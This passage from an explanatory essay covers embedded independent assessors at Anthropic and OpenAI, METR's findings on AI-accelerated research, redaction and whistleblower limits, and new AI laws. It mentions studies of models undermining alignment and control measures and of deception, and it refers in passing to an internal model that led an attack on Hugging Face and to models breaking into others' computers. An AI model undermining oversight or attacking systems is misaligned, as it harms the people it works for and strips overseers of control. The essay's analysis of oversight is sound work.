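METR has had the deepest access so far. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge.

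METR examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

METR also compared the risk report that Anthropic published in August with the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the public report, Anthropic described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. The public statement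 was literally true on that number, but "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, rather than to what it had observed in current ones. The review may have hastened the announcement, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

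Deeper access seems to have improved the criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions. The November reviewers could do more than point out a weak argument, because they could compare the public wording with the company's own figures.

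Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. In Bovens's terms, Anthropic had to explain itself to a forum that could question and judge it. The only consequence METR could impose was publicity, and Anthropic controlled part of what became public.

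### Outside assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's four embedded assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, have narrower assignments. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the methods that keep them aligned or under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week on-site review of how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

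In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised assessors "employee-like access". Critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) don't think the pilot provides it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot and the choice of assessors but agreed that the access fell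 short of what Altman had promised.

These limits matter more for unowned tasks than for most other subjects, because an assessor with a defined scope examines what somebody has already listed. An assessor would learn about the engineer's six logs from a chat channel, or from someone nobody had thought to put on the approved list. Von Arx said that interviews with employees "help you find your blind spots."

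OpenAI has reason to be careful because the information could help attackers or competitors, and the dismissals in October showed how serious the consequences can be when the company and its staff disagree about what an outsider may know. With an approved list, everyone at least knows which conversations are safe. The list could be a first step if OpenAI also told all its staff whom to ask to be added.

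Publication involves a similar trade-off. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix a problem before they publish it. Security researchers routinely allow this delay because announcing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. The delay needs an end date, though, or a finding could wait until after the model's release. A December 2025 comparison of the 12 companies' policies gave all of them zero for promising not to interfere with outsiders' findings. Apollo Research has at least secured the right to explain publicly what conditions and limits it worked under, so readers will know how much it could see.

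Since only the company can act on the findings, a report with 30 recommendations creates 30 tasks that may have no owner. A developer could require a named employee to answer each recommendation by a fixed date and let the assessors publish a list of those that went unanswered.

None of this work is sustained yet. OpenAI's pilots last weeks or months, and both companies chose to invite the assessors. Bank examiners, whom Anthropic uses as a comparison, return every year whether or not the bank wants them to.

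### Laws and public promises

Outside rules could keep an arrangement going after a company loses interest in it. Of these rules, only the EU's Code of Practice deals directly with how responsibility is divided. It separates the executives who own risks from the people who check them, which resembles the banks' three lines of defence and may have the same weakness. Because the Code assigns responsibility for whole risks, a developer could follow it and still have nobody to repeat the dose test.

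California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and fines them up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. It is unclear what counts as a violation, and a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one. A company that writes "the evaluations lead will repeat every safety test on the release version" takes on a legal risk that a company promising "appropriate testing" avoids. The law may therefore discourage developers from stating in their frameworks who is responsible for a task.

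Its rules on whistleblowers are more useful here. A large developer must let certain employees report serious dangers anonymously within the company, and must tell them every month what it is doing about the report, so somebody has to follow up. But the protection covers only staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and only catastrophic dangers, such as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, so it would not help an engineer with six false dose checks.

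Most safety work that falls between teams happens before a release, when the rules are weakest. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how American and European rules treat models that a company uses only internally. California's SB 53 requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use and a report within 15 days of a serious incident, but no independent body verifies what the company submits. New York's RAISE Act allows only 72 hours for incident reports but lacks SB 53's protection for whistleblowers.

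In Europe, a developer must reassess a model when its abilities change materially, and the developer decides what counts as material. The text of the EU AI Act suggests that it can cover a company's own use of a system, but it exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. It could be hard to tell whether that exemption applies to a model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI never meant to release.

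Laws usually survive a change of chief executive better than company policies do, but these laws are too new for anyone to know how strictly officials will enforce them.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence relies on promises. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. OpenAI has presented its embedded assessors as a way to keep its commitments under the Accord.

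Awkwardly, the auditors are due a month before the standards they might audit against. The companies may have wanted to get started, or to let the auditors help draft the standards. The standards could require each company to list the safety tasks that need several teams, with a name beside each task. Auditors could then ask a sample of the people named whether they know about the task and have time for it. OpenAI and Anthropic would have met a standard that required only a safety team long before their models broke into other people's computers.
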